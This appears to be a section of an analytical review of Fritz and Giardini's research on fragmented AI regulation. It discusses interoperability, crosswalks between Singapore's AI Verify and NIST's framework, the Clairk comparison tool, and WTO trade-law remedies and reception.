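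Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, summarise a discussion among policy experts. Participants broadly agreed that having many instruments "is not, in itself, the problem", and saw some fragmentation as a natural result of governments working towards shared norms. One speaker pointed out that governments may seem to diverge when they are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Others warned that harmonised rules could sink to the lowest standard everyone accepts.

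Some participants shared Fritz and Giardini's concern about small organisations and extended it to public bodies that adopt AI. A public hospital cannot move to another country when its obligations overlap, so counting market exits would miss its costs. But the summary is anonymised and reports opinions rather than measurements.

Crum makes a more theoretical case for variety. Under what political scientists call experimentalist governance, governments facing a new problem try different solutions, watch each other's results and copy what works. Rules may converge over time, or stay different where countries' circumstances differ. Crum thinks this describes the AI Act's place in the world better than the Brussels effect does, because nobody yet knows which instruments work best for AI. He also argues that regulation can help companies by giving customers a reason to trust their products, a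 benefit Fritz and Giardini's five steps leave out.

Experimentalism requires governments to pay attention to each other, but Crum's own account contains signs that they may not. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though China and every EU member state supported it. Crum also notes that China has seemed less interested in regulatory cooperation since the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model.

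Fritz and Giardini concede much of the case for variety. In their first finding, they write that diverse approaches could spur governments to learn from each other and lead to more effective regulation. In the Anatomy report, they call divergence "an opportunity for governments". They reject a universal rulebook as unrealistic and undesirable. In ProMarket, they suggest that a government drafting information rights could borrow Brazil's precise list of what companies must disclose, South Korea's procedure for requesting information and the EU's exceptions.

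Their disagreement with Crum is therefore mostly about timing. The abstract on the Digital Policy Alert site warns of a "hardening patchwork", and governments do find it harder to change a rule once companies and agencies have organised around it. But governments that align early have to choose a common rule before they know which one works. Canada's bill never took effect and South Korea's law is less than a year old, so although governments can already borrow each other's wording, they have few results by which to judge it.

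## What do the authors propose, and how was the work received?

Fritz and Giardini reject a universal AI rulebook because countries' competing interests and different values make some divergence inevitable. They want governments to aim for interoperability instead, and to start while most AI rules are still new.

Interoperability lies between two other degrees of alignment, coherence and harmonisation. In their 2023 essay on digital trade, the authors call rules coherent if they avoid inconsistent or conflicting demands across markets. Interoperability adds some form of mutual recognition, so that companies can operate smoothly under different rules. Harmonisation would make the rules the same, which the authors consider too ambitious.

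Suppose two countries both require makers of recruitment software to test it for bias, but one tells them to keep the test data for five years and the other tells them to delete it after one. Coherent rules would remove this conflict, though makers would still need to run two tests. If the rules were interoperable, each country would accept the other's test. If they were harmonised, there would be only one test.

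The ProMarket essay uses a looser definition of interoperability, "the crafting of bridges between varying regulatory environments". A document that compares two rulebooks meets this definition but not the 2023 one, because a company still has to prove compliance twice. Most of the authors' proposals for AI meet only the looser definition.

### A common vocabulary

Governments need to know which of their rules correspond before they can connect them. Fritz and Giardini offer their taxonomy as a "common language" for identifying these matches, and warn that unclear definitions can themselves cause fragmentation.

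*Trading with Intelligence*, the WTO secretariat's 2024 report on AI and trade, notes that there is no global agreement on AI terminology. UNESCO deliberately avoided a single definition of AI in its recommendation on AI ethics. The EU and the United States adopted a joint list of AI terms in 2023 but left AI itself undefined. However, the EU's AI Act and Brazil's bill use the OECD's definition of an "AI system" almost word for word, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI contains a nearly identical one.

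But a shared definition settles little. The EU and Brazil agree on what an AI system is but not on which systems need technical disclosure. Fritz and Giardini's vocabulary also covers duties. However, researchers apply it to laws that have already been written, and it would bring laws closer together only if legislators used it when drafting.

The authors' team has kept using the approach. The Digital Policy Alert now publishes quarterly roundups on online safety that follow a "common language" for that field.

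### Learning from other countries' laws

Fritz and Giardini compare the coordination of AI rules to multidimensional chess. They propose that governments first learn which policy areas affect AI, then distinguish the OECD's broad principles from the detailed duties that implement them, and study other governments' rules. Governments can also draw on what their own regulators have learned from older laws. Fritz and Giardini hope that governments will begin to develop best practices from what they learn.

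For a law on information rights, Fritz and Giardini suggest combining Brazilian, South Korean and EU provisions. The result might well be a better law, but it would give companies a fourth version to deal with. Borrowing reduces divergence only if countries borrow the same things. Agreed best practices would help, because later legislators would have one source to copy instead of three.

### The crosswalk between Singapore and the United States

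A crosswalk is a document that matches the items in one framework to those in another. The authors' example links AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, to the eleventh rulebook in the study, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with a software toolkit. The WTO describes it as a set of standard tests for principles such as fairness, explainability and robustness. NIST groups the advice in its framework under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To build a crosswalk, the agencies look for equivalent items in one framework for each item in the other.

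For example, NIST advises organisations to evaluate a system for bias and document the results, so a crosswalk would list this item next to AI Verify's fairness checks. A company that has completed the Singaporean checks can then see which parts of the American framework it has covered and what work remains.

This saves effort but gives the company no new rights, because both frameworks are voluntary and a crosswalk does not oblige a regulator to accept a test from abroad. The crosswalk is also only weak evidence that the same method would work for the EU's AI Act and China's regulations, for example. A rough match is useful for voluntary advice, but if the rules are binding, it could leave a company in breach of one set.

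The present status of the crosswalk is unclear. The two governments have cooperated more widely since October 2023, when they launched a dialogue on emerging technologies that includes a mapping exercise between their standard-setting bodies. In 2024 Singapore extended AI Verify to large language models under the name Project Moonshot. A crosswalk written for the original toolkit would need new entries to cover the tests for these models. Such updates would at least have an audience, since the foundation that develops AI Verify's testing tools has more than 110 members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft.

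### Clairk, the authors' software

Comparing rulebooks by hand is slow, so the authors' team at the Digital Policy Alert built software called CLaiRK (now spelled Clairk) to help policymakers, lawyers, journalists and the public. The team planned to develop the software over the first half of 2024.

The original version had three functions. Users could choose a tag from the taxonomy, such as human oversight, and the software would highlight the relevant passages in a rulebook. They could also compare rulebooks, and the software would find corresponding passages and mark the differences in colour. They could also ask a chatbot questions, and it would cite its sources.

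Fritz and Giardini write that they trained this chatbot "exclusively on the legal text of AI rules", but they also call it a retrieval-augmented generation system. Such a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The model is normally trained on far more than those documents. Limiting the search to legal texts makes the chatbot less likely to invent rules, but it still can, so users need to check the citations.

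The team still maintains Clairk and has expanded it well beyond the original eleven texts. Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection*, the catalogue of an older version, lists 12 public documents and 785 more for registered users. Its library of AI rulebooks has over 50 entries, including texts from Japan, Chile, Vietnam and El Salvador.

By August 2026 the Digital Policy Alert (DPA) was presenting Clairk mainly as a tracker of new laws, guidance and enforcement in the G20, Europe and Southeast Asia. Its home page advertised colour highlighting for comparing successive versions of a text, which is a different task from comparing countries. The original purpose remains, however, as Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026), which covers July 2026 and draws on the DPA's work, still directs readers to tools for navigating, comparing and chatting with AI rules.

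Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story* describes Clairk as free, but nearly all documents in the older catalogue require registration. The team has also connected its database of more than 23,000 policy changes to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so that users can query it in ordinary language. In a newsletter, the Digital Policy Alert (2026) offered this service free during a test period and announced paid subscriptions from April. The authors called their tracker and Clairk "public goods" in ProMarket. If they began charging for those tools too, the small companies they worry about would be among the first to lose access.

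### Remedies in trade law

In their 2023 essay, Fritz and Giardini looked for remedies in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers technical rules for goods. The agreement directs governments to use international standards where suitable and to avoid rules that restrict trade more than necessary. It also provides for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's rules or tests as equivalent to its own.

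Much of the digital economy consists of services, which fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) rather than the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). Fritz and Giardini propose rules for services similar to those in the TBT Agreement. They also want mutual recognition between digital trade agreements, the regional deals that set common rules for data and online commerce. Without it, these deals could divide the world into blocs.

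Some AI rules already come before the WTO's TBT Committee, because companies build AI into goods such as toys and cars. The EU notified the committee of its proposed AI Act in 2021, according to the WTO. From March 2022 to June 2023, members discussed concerns about the definition of an AI system and whether regulators could demand access to source code.

The committee has a good record of settling differences informally. Since 1995, governments have notified about 56,000 measures and raised about 830 concerns, and only 11 disputes have led to a formal ruling. Most of the measures presumably drew no objections, so it is more informative to compare the 11 disputes with the 830 concerns.

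Scholars who answered a WTO survey warned that governments may not notify rules that apply only to AI services, because GATS has no equivalent disciplines. Their warning supports Fritz and Giardini's proposal, but it is not fully independent, since Fritz was one of the ten respondents. Trade agreements do little to fill the gap. The WTO counts six with provisions on AI, and these mostly commit governments to try to cooperate.

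International standards also suit some AI rules better than others. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, whom the WTO quotes, seriously doubt that anyone can translate fundamental rights into general technical standards. Whether a system violates a right depends on local context and how courts interpret that right. Experts from many countries could probably agree on a test of whether a system keeps working when its input is noisy, but a standard for unfair discrimination would be much harder to write.

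The economist Daniel Trefler is more optimistic about the TBT Committee. In an opinion piece for the WTO report, he argues that the committee brings technical experts together with officials who understand the social side of a dispute.

### Which layers can the proposals reach?

The table below relates the proposals to the three layers of priority, requirement and scope. These links are inferred from how each proposal works and are not findings by Fritz and Giardini.

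| Proposal | Priority | Requirement | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Makes differences visible | Shows which duties correspond | Shows where the details differ |
| Study of other countries' laws | Little effect | Can bring new laws closer | Can bring new laws closer |
| Crosswalk | No effect | Matches duties that both sides have | Helps only if it compares details |
| TBT-like disciplines | No effect | Discourage needlessly restrictive duties | Move details towards international standards |
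| Mutual recognition | No effect | Works where both sides have the duty | Lets different versions coexist |

A crosswalk can align requirements, but it cannot resolve different priorities. A crosswalk between the Chinese and EU rulebooks could match their non-discrimination duties, but it would probably leave China's content moderation duties unmatched. It also could not determine how much weight either government should give to fairness.

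This limit may be less important for companies than it seems. They pay to comply with particular duties, so a different ranking of principles adds no cost if the duties are compatible. Priorities do matter when governments negotiate mutual recognition, because each government has to believe that the other's rules protect what it cares about most. For example, a government that puts fairness first has good reason to reject a foreign certificate that mainly covers record-keeping.

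### Reception

The most prominent use of the working paper is in the WTO's 2024 report, which summarizes the finding as "unintended fragmentation at the level of priority, requirement and scope". The word "fragmentation" overstates what the coding can show. In the working paper's abstract, the Digital Policy Alert warns that a patchwork of rules "risks" fragmenting the market. The WTO uses "fragmentation" for differences between the rules themselves, so a reader could easily conclude that the study had found a divided market.

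The WTO also cites the authors on the economic costs of divergence, which it lists as lost trade, smaller productivity gains and less innovation. It gives no estimate for this claim, but two figures elsewhere in the report could easily be mistaken for one.

In the WTO's simulations, AI raises trade growth by almost 14 percentage points by 2040 in the best case and just under 7 in the most cautious one. These scenarios differ in how evenly countries adopt AI and how much productivity rises, not in how far their laws diverge. The other figure, from a joint OECD and WTO study, is a potential loss of more than 1 percent of real GDP if data flow rules split along geopolitical lines.

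The report's most direct evidence on AI rules comes from one company. Humera Malik, head of Canvass AI, a start-up that sells AI for industry, told a WTO workshop that diverging rules strain her company's resources and affect its entry into new markets.

The WTO extends the finding to laws outside the study, such as copyright. Japan allows developers to train AI on copyrighted works without permission, even for commercial use. The EU lets copyright owners opt out of commercial uses, and Brazil's bill limits its exception to institutions such as research organisations, museums and libraries. A developer might therefore need permission to use the same training data in one country but not in another, and a comparison of AI rulebooks would only partly capture this difference.

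The secretariat published the report under its own responsibility, and the report does not necessarily reflect the views of WTO members, so none of this amounts to endorsement by governments. Trade ministers from the Asia-Pacific region received the report for information at their meeting in South Korea in May 2025.

The OECD has a similar aim to Fritz and Giardini's. When it revised its AI Principles in May 2024, it added a call for "interoperable" governance, meaning compatible rules rather than identical ones. The addition came before the working paper, so the paper cannot have prompted it.

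The research paper *Comparing Apples to Oranges* has much the same goal as Fritz and Giardini's work, a systematic way to compare AI rules across countries and over time. Its intended users also include trade unions and civil society groups. The paper shows that others saw a need for such comparisons, but it uses a separate taxonomy, so it does not validate Fritz and Giardini's coding.

The working paper appears to have drawn no published criticism. This may reflect limited attention rather than agreement, since neither the WTO nor the 2025 taxonomy tests the paper's coding or its economic claims. Guo and Zhang's argument about shared words with different meanings comes closest to an objection. If they are right, a common vocabulary could give the same label to rules with different purposes, and a crosswalk built on those labels would mislead companies that relied on it.
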